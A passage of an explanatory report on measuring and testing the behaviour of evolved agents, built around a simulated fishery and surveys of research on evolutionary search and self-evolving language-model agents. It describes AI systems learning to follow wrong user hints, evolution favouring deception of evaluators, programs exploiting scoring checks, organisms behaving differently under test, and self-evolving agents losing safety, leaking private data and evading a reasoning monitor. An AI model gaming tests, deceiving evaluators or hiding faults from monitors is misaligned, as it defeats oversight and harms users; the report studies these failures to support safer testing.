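| Mean | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The covariance is the mean of w × z minus the product of the two means, or 2.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1. Without mutation, the next generation has 0, 2, 4 and 4 violations, so selection has raised the mean number of violations from 1.5 to 2.5.

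Suppose that one of boat D's two copies mutates into a rule with no violations. The mutation term is −4/4 = −1, which cancels the effect of selection and keeps the mean at 1.5. Anyone who watched only the average would see nothing wrong, but violations would start to rise if somebody later lowered the mutation rate. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes the same split for a different purpose, to find out how much of an algorithm's progress comes from selection and how much from crossover and mutation.

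The designer can even get this warning before any copying, by calculating how many copies each boat can expect. In the second generation of the four-boat example at the start, only one boat poached, with five reef hauls. It landed 20 tonnes against an average of 13.25, so under roulette-wheel selection it could expect 20/13.25 = 1.51 copies. Selection alone should therefore raise the average from 1.25 reef hauls per boat to 1.51 × 5/4 = 1.89. Using expected copies also removes the luck of the spins, which can easily outweigh the effect of selection in a small fleet.

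The covariance can be positive even if the fitness function does not depend on the violation. Suppose each string had a sixth digit that determined whether the boat dumped its rubbish at sea, with no effect on its catch. If the first boat to find the bank after season 50 happened to dump its rubbish, its descendants would come to make up much of the fleet, and dumping would spread with them.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found a similar effect when they trained a small language model by reinforcement learning. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then tested how far a wrong hint could sway the model. The trained model followed almost every wrong hint if the training hints had been right at least half the time, but ignored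 wrong hints if the training hints had been right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options. Adding up the covariances over the 100 training steps gave the total change in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that it always follows the hint.

Nobody rewarded the model for obeying users, but obeying them often led to the right answer. Soubki and colleagues therefore recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not just at the end. They also caution that the equation accounts for changes from one step to the next but does not forecast later ones.

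Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which of them get computing power. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, his model predicts that evolution will favour both. The covariance helps to explain why:

Cov(ability + deception, deception) = Cov(ability, deception) + Var(deception)

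The variance in deception is positive whenever some systems deceive more than others. Selection therefore favours deception unless the deceivers are so much less able that the other term outweighs the variance term. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, but the reef rule spread when reproduction depended on an objective count of tonnes.

The warning sign fails in two cases. In season 49, every boat follows the legal rule 10111, so there are no violations and the covariance is zero, even though a reef rule would spread as soon as it appeared. The covariance is also zero if every boat makes seven hauls on the reef, because selection has no differences to act on. A zero is therefore reassuring only if the mean is also low, and then only about rules already in the fleet.

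### Mapping what could evolve

Quality-diversity methods help with rules that have not yet appeared. They search for the best example of each of many kinds of behaviour instead of a single best solution. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm picks a stored candidate, varies it, runs the new version and assigns it to a cell according to its behaviour. It keeps the new version if the cell is empty or if the new version scores better than the candidate already there. A low-scoring candidate can therefore survive if no other candidate behaves as it does.

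Suppose the boats can steer freely, and each haul just outside the reef yields 3.5 tonnes because fish swim out over the edge. A map of the best catches in tonnes might look like this:

| Where the boat fishes | 1 to 3 hauls | 4 to 7 hauls |
|---|---|---|
| On the reef | 12 | 28 |
| Within 1 km of the reef | 10.5 | 24.5 |
| Anywhere else | 9 | 21 |

A designer who sees this map before the fleet evolves can expect problems at the edge of the reef, because closing the reef removes the map's top row and the best remaining catch is then just outside the boundary. The designer can find edge fishing without first thinking of it as a violation, but only because someone chose distance from the reef as a feature. A grid that recorded only the number of hauls and the time of day would not have separated edge fishing from other behaviour.

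An empty cell means that the search found no such behaviour, not that it is impossible. The map shows how good each behaviour can be, but not how likely evolution is to produce it. Because each cell keeps only the rule with the best score, a harmful rule with a mediocre catch may disappear from the map. To find harmful rules, a designer can run the search again with the number of violations as the score, so that each cell keeps the rule with the most violations.

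### Reading the evolved rule

A designer can also look at the rule itself. This is easy with the fishery's five-digit rules, since any agent whose rule begins with 11 fishes on the reef. *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives* (2023) applies this approach to much richer rules. It uses two handwritten models, one of flocking birds and one of people who influence each other's opinions. It then tries to recover each agent's rule from the data these models produced, using genetic programming, which evolves short computer programs. The programs started empty and could use only basic operations such as adding, dividing and comparing.

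The best flocking program had 21 lines, and software reduced it to four by removing steps that did not affect the result. The researchers could identify everything in the original rule in those four lines. Each bird keeps some of its momentum, matches its neighbours' direction, moves towards larger groups and avoids birds that are too close. It flies at a constant speed of 4.999, compared with 5 in the original.

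They could also read the earlier versions of the program. In one version, the error fell from 193.6 to 146.9 because the program had learned to keep the birds' speed constant. But that version had lost the part that keeps birds apart, which an earlier version had and a later one learned again. The program could therefore have failed a standard that required the birds to keep their distance just as its score improved, and the score would not have shown the failure.

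The opinion model was harder to read. In the original, two people influence each other only if their opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than 0.2. The evolved program compares powers of the difference and doesn't contain the number 0.2. The researchers had to rearrange the formula and plot it to find that it switched at almost exactly 0.2. Since the rule has only two inputs, they could also plot its output for every possible pair of opinions. This plot showed when the program moved one person's opinion twice as far as the other's, which was not visible in the simulated crowd.

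Selecting for short programs might seem an obvious way to make them readable. The researchers added a penalty to the error:

score to minimise = error + α × (number of lines)²

Progress stopped as soon as the length penalty took effect. The researchers suspected that it was removing unused lines, which later mutations need as raw material. With the penalty, the opinion program had far fewer lines that affected the result, only nine, but the flocking programs had no fewer. The researchers describe the evolved logic as only partly interpretable.

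They also knew what to look for because they had written the original rules, whereas someone reading the rules of an evolved fishing fleet has no original to compare them with. Different code can also produce the same behaviour. Two of the best opinion programs looked different but were identical once simplified, while small changes to a program sometimes altered its score completely. A map of possible behaviour should therefore sort rules by what the agents do rather than by how similar their code looks.

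Reading a program is most useful for finding behaviour that occurs only under rare conditions. If the program contains the instruction "if the patrol is in port, go to the reef", a reader can find it even if the patrol never stayed in port during testing. But reading one boat's rule reveals little about how the fleet will behave. Rule 10111 is legal and easy to understand, yet twenty boats that follow it will empty the fishing ground.

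### Who decides what is appropriate?

Every measurement so far depends on somebody's decision about what to forbid. Yuan and colleagues could avoid most of those decisions because each of their rules comes from a clause in the aircraft's handbook, but evolved fishing boats have no handbook. Levy and colleagues drew up their categories from incident reports, published frameworks and interviews with ten senior people in large organisations. They also ranked the sources of rules, putting the organisation's policies first, then the user's wishes, then the instructions for the task. This is a reasonable way to find out what organisations worry about, but those organisations' customers might have produced a different list and ranking.

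In *The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation*, Shults, Wildman and Dignum (2018) ask "By whose standards?" of any model that claims a good purpose. Wildman's example is a simulation of extremist groups, in which groups lasted longest when they demanded great sacrifices and had a charismatic leader who lived by his own teachings. The modellers had unintentionally produced a criterion for choosing which leaders to assassinate. Someone who believes that killing is always wrong would refuse to act on it, while someone who judges actions by their consequences, as Wildman does, might consider acting on it better than doing nothing. More runs of the simulation would not settle that disagreement.

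Wildman adds that the modellers' simplifications helped produce this result. They represented the whole group by one leader and left out people's ties to other groups, which often moderate extreme views. A fact about the model can therefore look like a moral recommendation about the world.

In Dignum's example, a smoking ban comes into force in a simulated café. Each customer gives priority to the law, to what others do, or to private conviction. A customer who smokes because most of the others do is following a social norm but breaking the law. A compliance rate for the café can therefore be interpreted only after somebody chooses which norm it measures.

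One proposed answer is a code of ethics. According to Shults and colleagues, calls for ethical guidelines in simulation began in the 1980s, but no code was widely accepted until 2002. Some social simulation researchers now want a code for their own field. They argue that individual modellers disagree too much to regulate themselves, that university ethics committees apply different standards and sometimes put the university's interests first, and that existing codes for psychologists or engineers cover only part of the work. Under a draft code, modellers would consult the people they model, be open about their assumptions, and plan for unintended uses of their models.

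The people affected by a fishery model would then have a say in what it measures, rather than leaving that to the designer alone. But the evidence from other professions is that a code does little without training and enforcement, and the people who draft it may have interests of their own. The code also binds the modellers and not the simulated boats, so it can require a ministry to consult the skippers but cannot determine how close to the reef the boats may fish.

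Suppose the ministry wants no hauls inside the boundary, while the skippers ask for a tolerance of 100 metres because boats drift. The same log may show 12 violations under the ministry's rule and 3 under the skippers'. Both counts are correct, and neither shows which rule is better. Once they agree on a rule, measurement can establish how often the fleet breaks it, within limits that depend on the number of runs. It can also show whether selection is favouring those violations and how much catch the fleet loses because of the closure. It cannot show whether the closure is worth that loss, or whether one collapse in 100 runs is acceptable to a village that depends on the fish.

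Some disputes that seem to be about values are partly about facts. If the skippers say that fishing along the edge does the reef no harm, the ministry can compare simulations with and without the edge boats. If the fish stock inside the reef falls by half when the boats are present, the skippers are wrong about the simulated reef. The ministry still has to decide whether the closure was meant to protect fish that swim out of it.

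## How much testing is enough, and what can a test miss?

Once the ministry and the skippers agree on what counts as a violation, they still have to decide how many runs would show that a fleet complies. The stock standard allows a collapse in at most 1 run in 100. A hundred runs without a collapse would not prove compliance, because a fleet that collapses twice as often as the standard allows would produce such a record 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

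### What a clean record shows

Suppose that each run collapses with probability p and that no run affects any other. All n runs are then clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. For larger n, the limit is approximately p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, which gives np ≈ 3.

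| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The fishery therefore needs about 300 runs without a collapse (299 by the exact formula). A plan that allows one collapse needs 473 runs, and one that allows two needs 628. The ministry has to choose the plan in advance, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the results look good gives a bad fleet extra chances to pass.

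A fleet that meets the standard can also fail the test. One that collapses in 0.5% of runs meets the standard comfortably, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 runs without a collapse. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so a fleet has to be much better than the standard requires to pass reliably.

Drug regulators use the 3/n shortcut too, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only 30 of the fishery's 300 clean runs include a severe storm, the limit for stormy runs is about 10%, compared with 1% for all runs.

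The closed-area standard requires a rate of zero, which no number of clean runs can prove. If the boats' rules come from a grammar that has no action for going to the reef, the grammar is better evidence than 3,000 clean runs.

### Three hundred runs of ten fleets

Evolving a fleet usually takes much longer than running it once, so a tester might evolve ten fleets from separate random starts and run each one 30 times. Suppose all 300 runs are clean, and the ministry wants to know how safe the next fleet evolved in the same way will be.

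The answer depends on how much the fleets differ. If each fleet collapses either in all of its runs or in none, 30 runs of one fleet are no more informative than one. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. If 26% of newly evolved fleets were prone to collapse, a tester would still draw ten good ones in a row about 5% of the time.

The 26% limit on the overall collapse rate is the worst case. If the bad fleets collapse in only one run in ten, 30 runs of each fleet would expose 96% of them, and the limit falls to 2.7%. If all fleets are equally risky, the limit is 1%. But testing ten fleets gives little evidence of how much fleets differ, so a cautious ministry should assume 26%.

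A ministry that is about to install one frozen fleet has a simpler problem, because it can run that fleet 300 times and apply the 1% limit to it. If the ministry is approving a method of evolving fleets, it would do better to test 300 fleets once each.

Test results can also depend on each other over time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. One failure may corrupt the program's internal state and cause the next, and difficult inputs may arrive together, as when an aircraft flies through bad weather. The paper models this using the overall failure rate and the probability that another failure follows a failure.

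Suppose a fleet fishes on the reef in 1% of seasons, and after each such season has a 90% chance of fishing there again the next season. The fleet then has a 73% chance of not fishing there at all in 300 consecutive seasons, compared with 5% if the seasons were independent. Three hundred seasons of one long run are therefore a much weaker test than 300 separate runs.

Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability* that ignoring even a slight correlation between tests can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic, although assuming independence does not always lead to overconfidence. Salako and Zhao also found scenarios in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster, which a record with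 no failures cannot provide.

### Picking the best of many

The 1% limit no longer holds if the tester chose the fleet because of its clean record. A fleet that collapses in 1.5% of runs breaks the standard and has only a 1% chance of passing the 300-run test. But if a designer evolves 100 such fleets and tests them all, there is a 66% chance that at least one passes. The chosen fleet therefore needs to be tested again on 300 new runs.

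*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that search methods overstated the accuracy of the programs they selected. The programs directed a language model through competition mathematics, and the searches scored each one on a small, noisy set of answers and kept the best. When the researchers scored the winners ten more times on the same questions, the winners' accuracy was lower than the searches had reported. Repeating every test often enough to remove the noise would take a lot of computation, so the researchers recommend a short first test for all programs and a longer one for the best fifth. They estimate that this takes half as much computation as giving every program the longer test.

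Picking the best of many results also affects comparisons between search methods. Suppose that method A always evolves a boat that lands 18 tonnes, while method B usually produces one that lands 15 but reaches 21 in 5% of searches. In a single search, A wins 95% of the time. If we run each method 40 times and report only its best boat, B wins 87% of the time. A designer who can run only one search should still choose A.

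Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found such reversals among three systems in which a language model rewrites programs. They ran each system 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about broadcasting data cheaply, the system EvoX came last when they compared single searches and first when they compared each system's best of 40.

Extra searches can also reveal exploits. Another task was to schedule 100 database transactions in as little time as possible. Two of the 40 searches by a system called AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. This program scored more than four times as high as any previous result because the scoring program did not check that the schedule was complete. A researcher who ran only three searches would have had an 85% chance of missing this exploit.

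### Equal budgets

A comparison is also unfair if one method gets more resources than the other. Researchers often test whether evolution helps by comparing it with independent sampling, in which the language model writes every program from scratch. They usually allow both methods the same number of programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much this favours evolution. Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, largely determine the cost of running it.

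The researchers replayed 600 logged searches. Each evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens to generate, because each request to the model includes the program to be changed and some earlier ones. An independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. When both methods generated the same number of programs, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens. With equal tokens and the exploits removed, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was 23% to 28%.

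Checking the programs reduced evolution's measured advantage more than equalizing tokens did, although the paper's title attributes the difference to tokens. On the scheduling task, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, with or without equal token budgets. The ratio fell to 1.02 only after the researchers reran the programs and rejected those that skipped transactions. With exploits removed, switching to equal tokens reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%.

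Selection also multiplies an exploit by copying the programs that use it. In the logs of the worst search, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. Independent sampling copies nothing, so the model would have had to find the exploit separately for each program.

Evolution may still be useful, since it was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had levelled off. The main experiment used GPT-5-mini; with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average advantage at equal tokens was 30%. Other studies also disagree about simple methods. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem, and a simple form of repeated sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that these simple methods do worse on the three kinds of task it examines, but that another simple method, which it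 proposes, is competitive.

Sometimes the simpler method is an ordinary genetic algorithm, as in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), which concerns codes that protect quantum computers from errors. When codes were scored only on how much information they could hold, a genetic algorithm scored 47% higher than a search guided by a language model, with 14,000 evaluations instead of 213,000. But on a measure that also counted protection against errors, codes from another genetic algorithm reached at most 4, compared with 12 for codes from the language model's search.

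The designer's instructions also affect the result. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs when it was given expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend giving all methods the same model, hints and search space.

### Organisms that stopped for the test

A fleet can also pass every run and still misbehave in use, if its rules respond to some difference between the test and the real setting. Lehman and colleagues describe such a case from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without improvements in speed confusing the results.

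He therefore tried to block those improvements. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, the system deleted it.

Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The test therefore recorded no copying, although the same organisms copied themselves faster than their ancestors in the normal environment.

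Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that gave them speed. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in normal conditions.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage. While the population was evolving, his system deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

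The test was a form of selection, so no organism had to recognise it as a test or intend to pass it. It removed mutants that copied themselves quickly under the test inputs and kept those that did not, however they behaved under other inputs. A mutation that switched off copying under the test inputs could therefore survive together with faster copying under other inputs.

The fishery would have the same problem if its boats had thermometers and an inspector tested every new boat in one simulated season, always with the water at 12 °C. A rule that avoids the reef at 12 °C and fishes there at any other temperature would pass. Varying the temperature would expose this rule, but not necessarily one that poaches at random. A boat that poaches in half of all seasons has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a ten-season test, while one that poaches in 1 season in 100 has about a 90% chance.

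Evidence that the boats behave well therefore has to come from a held-out test that resembles actual use as closely as possible. Even then, a rule may respond to a difference between the test and actual use that the tester overlooked, so the fleet also needs monitoring while in use.

### Evolution as the tester

The tester can also use selection, evolving test conditions instead of choosing them at random, with a fitness function that rewards conditions under which the fleet fails. Military analysts do something similar by hand in red teaming, where they play the enemy to find weaknesses in their own plans. Automated red teaming uses a search algorithm, usually an evolutionary one, to play the enemy in an agent-based simulation of combat.

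In an early test in *Breaking Blue*, Upton, Johnson and McDonald evolved attackers against building guards whose behaviour stayed fixed. The test ran for 25 generations of 80 candidates, and each candidate's fitness was its average over 50 simulations, for a total of 100,000 simulations. In another early experiment, set in a city, changing only the attackers' behavioural settings raised their survival by 27%. The defenders' plan therefore had weaknesses that an enemy could exploit just by behaving differently.

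In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011) searched for ways past three patrol boats guarding a coast. A genetic algorithm set the speed of the unarmed attacking boats and how strongly they approached or avoided other boats. With two attackers, it found routes around the patrols. With three, one boat distracted the patrols while the other two got through. The evolved attackers reached the land almost every time.

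The scoring formula helps to explain the decoy:

fitness = share of runs that succeed × (number of attackers)² − average losses + number of attackers

With three boats, reliable success is worth 9 points and losing a boat subtracts 1. A plan that always succeeds and always loses one boat scores 9 − 1 + 3 = 11 out of a possible 12. A smuggler who cared more about losing a boat might never use this plan. Ranjeet and colleagues say experts should check what the search finds.

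The simulation can also mislead the search. Earlier studies of attacks on anchored ships found that the best routes had three turning points. *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming* (Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues, 2010) gives a possible reason. The simulation stopped before the attackers could reach a fourth turning point, so longer routes may never have been tested fairly. A search can also find failures that exist only because the simulator is faulty.

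Defenders who change their plan after such a search may create a new weakness, so some researchers evolve both sides. In *Investigating the Dynamics of Competition*, McDonald and Upton (2005) let two forces take turns, each evolving for 30 generations against the other's best candidates. The best scores hardly changed from one turn to the next. This may mean that both sides had found robust plans, or that the eight evolving settings made little difference. McDonald and Upton treat their findings as exploratory.

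*Red teaming with coevolution* (Hingston and Preuss, 2011) presents an algorithm designed for this purpose, which evolves strong strategies together with the most dangerous counter-strategies. In the fishery, it would give the ministry a good patrol plan and the poaching tactics most likely to defeat it. The plan's average result against all poachers could hide those tactics. The algorithm solved an artificial problem well, and Hingston and Preuss report that it also gave useful insights into a realistic scenario.

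A failure found by such a search shows what can happen in the simulation, but not how often it would happen. Selection copies the conditions that cause failures, so later generations contain far more of them than ordinary use would. Even if 60% of the search's runs end in collapse, the fleet may collapse only once in 10,000 ordinary runs. The 3/n limit holds only when the tester draws runs at random from the conditions of use, so it does not apply to a search that finds no failures.

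To estimate how often a failure will occur, the tester needs to know how often the conditions that cause it occur. Suppose the search finds that the fleet collapses whenever there are three poor seasons in a row. If each season has a 10% chance of being poor, independently of the others, this will happen in about 4% of 50-season runs, and the fleet breaks the stock standard. If the chance is 5%, it will happen in only about 0.6% of runs, and the fleet may meet the standard unless it also collapses in other ways.

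The closed-area standard allows no violations, so their frequency does not matter, and a search for violations is a better test than the same number of random runs.

### From the simulation to the water

All of these tests use simulated boats. Roboticists call the differences between a simulation and the real world the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) traces it to differences in dynamics, sensing, control and system design. For example, a real boat may drift more than a simulated one or receive a less accurate position. Running more simulations does not reduce such errors, so the 1% limit from 300 clean runs applies only to the simulated fishery.

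Evolution can widen the gap by pushing agents close to a limit. Suppose one of the boats at the reef's edge evolves to fish 20 metres outside the boundary. In the simulation it never drifts from that position. If real boats drift in either direction with a standard deviation of 50 metres, 34% of its hauls will fall inside the reef. For a boat that evolves to fish 150 metres outside, the figure is about 0.1%. Both boats have a perfect record in the simulation, where they differ only in their distance from the boundary.

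*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* tested several ways of evolving neural networks to control robot swarms, both in simulation and on real robots. The methods performed similarly in simulation, and the few differences between them disappeared on the real robots. Advanced methods did no better than a simple one. The real robots also clustered more, mostly against the walls. They got stuck where the simulated robots had slid past each other and along the walls, probably because the simulation underestimated friction.

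A ranking from simulation may therefore be a poor guide to real-world performance, even when it is based on many runs. According to *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, most earlier studies of evolved swarms never went beyond simulation, so they left this untested. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* points out that simulation is fast, safe and inexpensive, which is probably the main reason researchers relied on it.

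A second simulator can reveal some problems before anyone builds a robot. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) took two agents that had coevolved a way of signalling in a flat, two-dimensional world and moved them to a three-dimensional one with contact and friction. The communication behaviour persisted but only partly served its purpose. Agents that fail in a second simulator depend on details of the first, but those that succeed in both may still fail in reality, especially if both simulators leave out the same thing.

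Simulated training can transfer well to the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* cites drones that trained in simulation and then beat human champions at racing. Many recent systems also keep learning in the real world. *RoboBridge* (2026) evolves a robot's skills in simulation and then refines them over ten real attempts, with an update after each. In tests on three tasks, with 15 real trials of each, skills taken directly from simulation helped the robots, and the ten real attempts improved performance further.

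Fifteen trials are enough to show a large improvement, but not to show that failures are rare. Even if a robot succeeded in all 15, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 18%. After ten updates, the robot's skills are also no longer exactly those tested in the simulation.

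## Does the evidence still hold when the system goes on adapting?

Suppose a fleet passes 300 runs with its rules frozen, and the ministry then lets the boats keep evolving at sea. Copying the rules of all twenty boats means copying 100 digits. At a mutation rate of 1% per digit, the chance that none of them flips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the fleet in the second season will probably differ slightly from the one that passed.

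The 1% limit on the collapse rate came from runs of one particular set of rules. If one boat's rules change, the fleet may well behave as before, but nobody has tested the new set. To get a limit that covers an evolving fleet, the ministry could run the simulation 300 times with evolution switched on, each time for as many seasons as the fleet will spend at sea. That limit would allow for changes in the rules, but only under conditions like those in the simulation. It would not cover how the boats adapt if the fish move in a way that nobody simulated.

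### Losses too small to notice

In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) calculate that if compliance falls by 1% per generation, 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of the original level is left after 50 generations. Nobody observed this rate, and the calculation assumes that every generation loses the same fraction and that nothing restores the loss.

Testing each version only against the one before can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a fleet complies in 95% of runs, and that rate falls by 1% of its current value each generation. The next generation complies in 94%, but two tests of 300 runs often differ by 2 percentage points through chance alone. An inspector who allows for that will probably pass nearly every generation, even though by the fiftieth the fleet complies in only 57% of runs. If the inspector instead compares each generation with the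 original fleet, the gap after ten generations is 9 points, which 300 runs are enough to reveal.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Recent measurements of drift come mainly from agents built on language models. Such an agent may retrain its model on tasks it invents, store lessons in memory, write tools for later use, or rearrange the sequence of steps it follows. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that accepted changes persist and influence later ones, so faults can accumulate.

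*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied all four kinds of change. All the models that retrained on their own data became less safe. The researchers tested two of them every 10 steps during 200 steps of training and found a gradual decline. Safety fell even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the retraining.

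For memory, a coding agent spent three rounds solving software problems and noting strategies. For workflow, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving how another agent solved coding tasks. Shao and colleagues asked both agents for harmful code before and after these changes, and again after adding a short instruction meant to repair the damage:

| Agent and response | Before | After | With added instruction |
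|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow made three attempts at each task, then combined them or chose among them. This looked harmless, but the workflow tended to favour more detailed attempts, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

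In another experiment, behaviour changed suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. With ten questions per test, one answer moves the result by 10 points, so the exact course of the decline is uncertain.

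Some of the comparisons are weaker than others. Notes give an agent new lessons but also lengthen its prompt. The researchers did not test a prompt padded with irrelevant text, which could have separated the two effects. In the tool experiment, agents based on eight models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and in 76% for the worst model. That experiment had no comparison without tool reuse, so it shows that such agents are often unsafe but not that evolving made them less safe.

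### A twin that does not evolve

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving agent with a non-evolving twin. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional person, whose emails, calendars, finances and other records filled 89 files. In each of 48 sequences, the evolving agent worked through five tasks and could use the feedback to change its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched evolution off and gave both twins five safety tests. One way to fail was to pass on private details that the recipient did not need.

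Across three language models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their non-evolving twins failed none. The evolved agents also completed more of the tasks, 47% compared with 36%. The twins' lack of failures is partly due to the test design, because Das and colleagues began with tests that the non-evolving agent passed, then revised them to find versions that only the evolved agent would fail.

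A fairer comparison counts every version they tried. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins 833 (24%). Both failed in 591 cases, only the evolved agent in 514, and only the twin in 242. In these tests, evolution therefore raised the failure rate by about 8 percentage points instead of 44. Even this smaller figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the versions came from a search for failures and many were revisions of the same task. Kimi K2.5, a language model, judged all the results, including its own.

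Agents that changed their tools failed most often, in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for those that changed their instructions and 37% for those that changed their memories. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read the reasoning of the Kimi agents. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For agents that changed their tools, it caught only 55% of the harmful outputs, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was inside the tool.

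### From one agent to a population

The agents in these studies mostly edit themselves on purpose, in response to feedback, unlike the candidates in a genetic algorithm. A bad note can also stay in an agent's memory without having to compete with better ones. Language models start with safety training that later changes can wear away, while the boats had none. Because of these differences, the percentages above should not be applied to a fleet.

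Some of the findings probably carry over. In both kinds of system, behaviour can get worse while performance on the task improves, as when a boat lands a record catch by poaching. A fleet can also change suddenly, since a reef rule can spread to most of the boats within five generations. The method of comparison carries over best. A ministry could keep a frozen copy of the tested fleet and run it in simulation under the same conditions as the evolving one. The cause is probably the season if both fleets get worse, and adaptation if only the evolving one does.

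### The claim that safety must decline

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that some drift is unavoidable. They claim that no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human correction, and unchanging safety.

Let π\* be the outputs that an ideally safe system would produce, with their probabilities, and let Θ(t) be the state of all the agents in round t. Isolation means that the next state depends only on the current one and on chance, with no new information about π\*. It follows that

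I(π\*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π\*; Θ(t))

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A photocopy of a photocopy can be no closer to the original document than the first copy was. But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal. It proves that isolated agents cannot gain information about safety, and not that they must lose any.

The argument for a loss needs further assumptions. The agents learn from a sample of N of their own outputs. A kind of output with probability p is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so a safe response that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Wang and colleagues then assume that if a response and everything similar to it are missing, the response becomes less likely on average, because nothing in the training maintains it.

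The fishery has a close parallel in the sixth digit that controlled whether a boat dumps its rubbish at sea. Suppose that every boat starts out clean. The digit does not affect the catch, so selection does not maintain it, and mutation flips it in 1% of copies. After t generations, the expected share of clean boats is

½ + ½ × 0.98ᵗ

which is 68% after 50 generations. (It is higher than 60% because some dumping boats mutate back.) If clean boats landed more fish, selection would work against this decline.

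An unchangeable rule can also keep a fleet out of the closed area. If the fleet's grammar contains no trip to the reef, it can evolve forever without an inspector and never fish there. This does not contradict the theorem, because Wang and colleagues define safety as a match with the whole range of ideal outputs. By that definition, a system that gives only safe answers becomes less safe if its answers become less varied. The closed-area standard is much less demanding, so an isolated fleet can keep meeting it.

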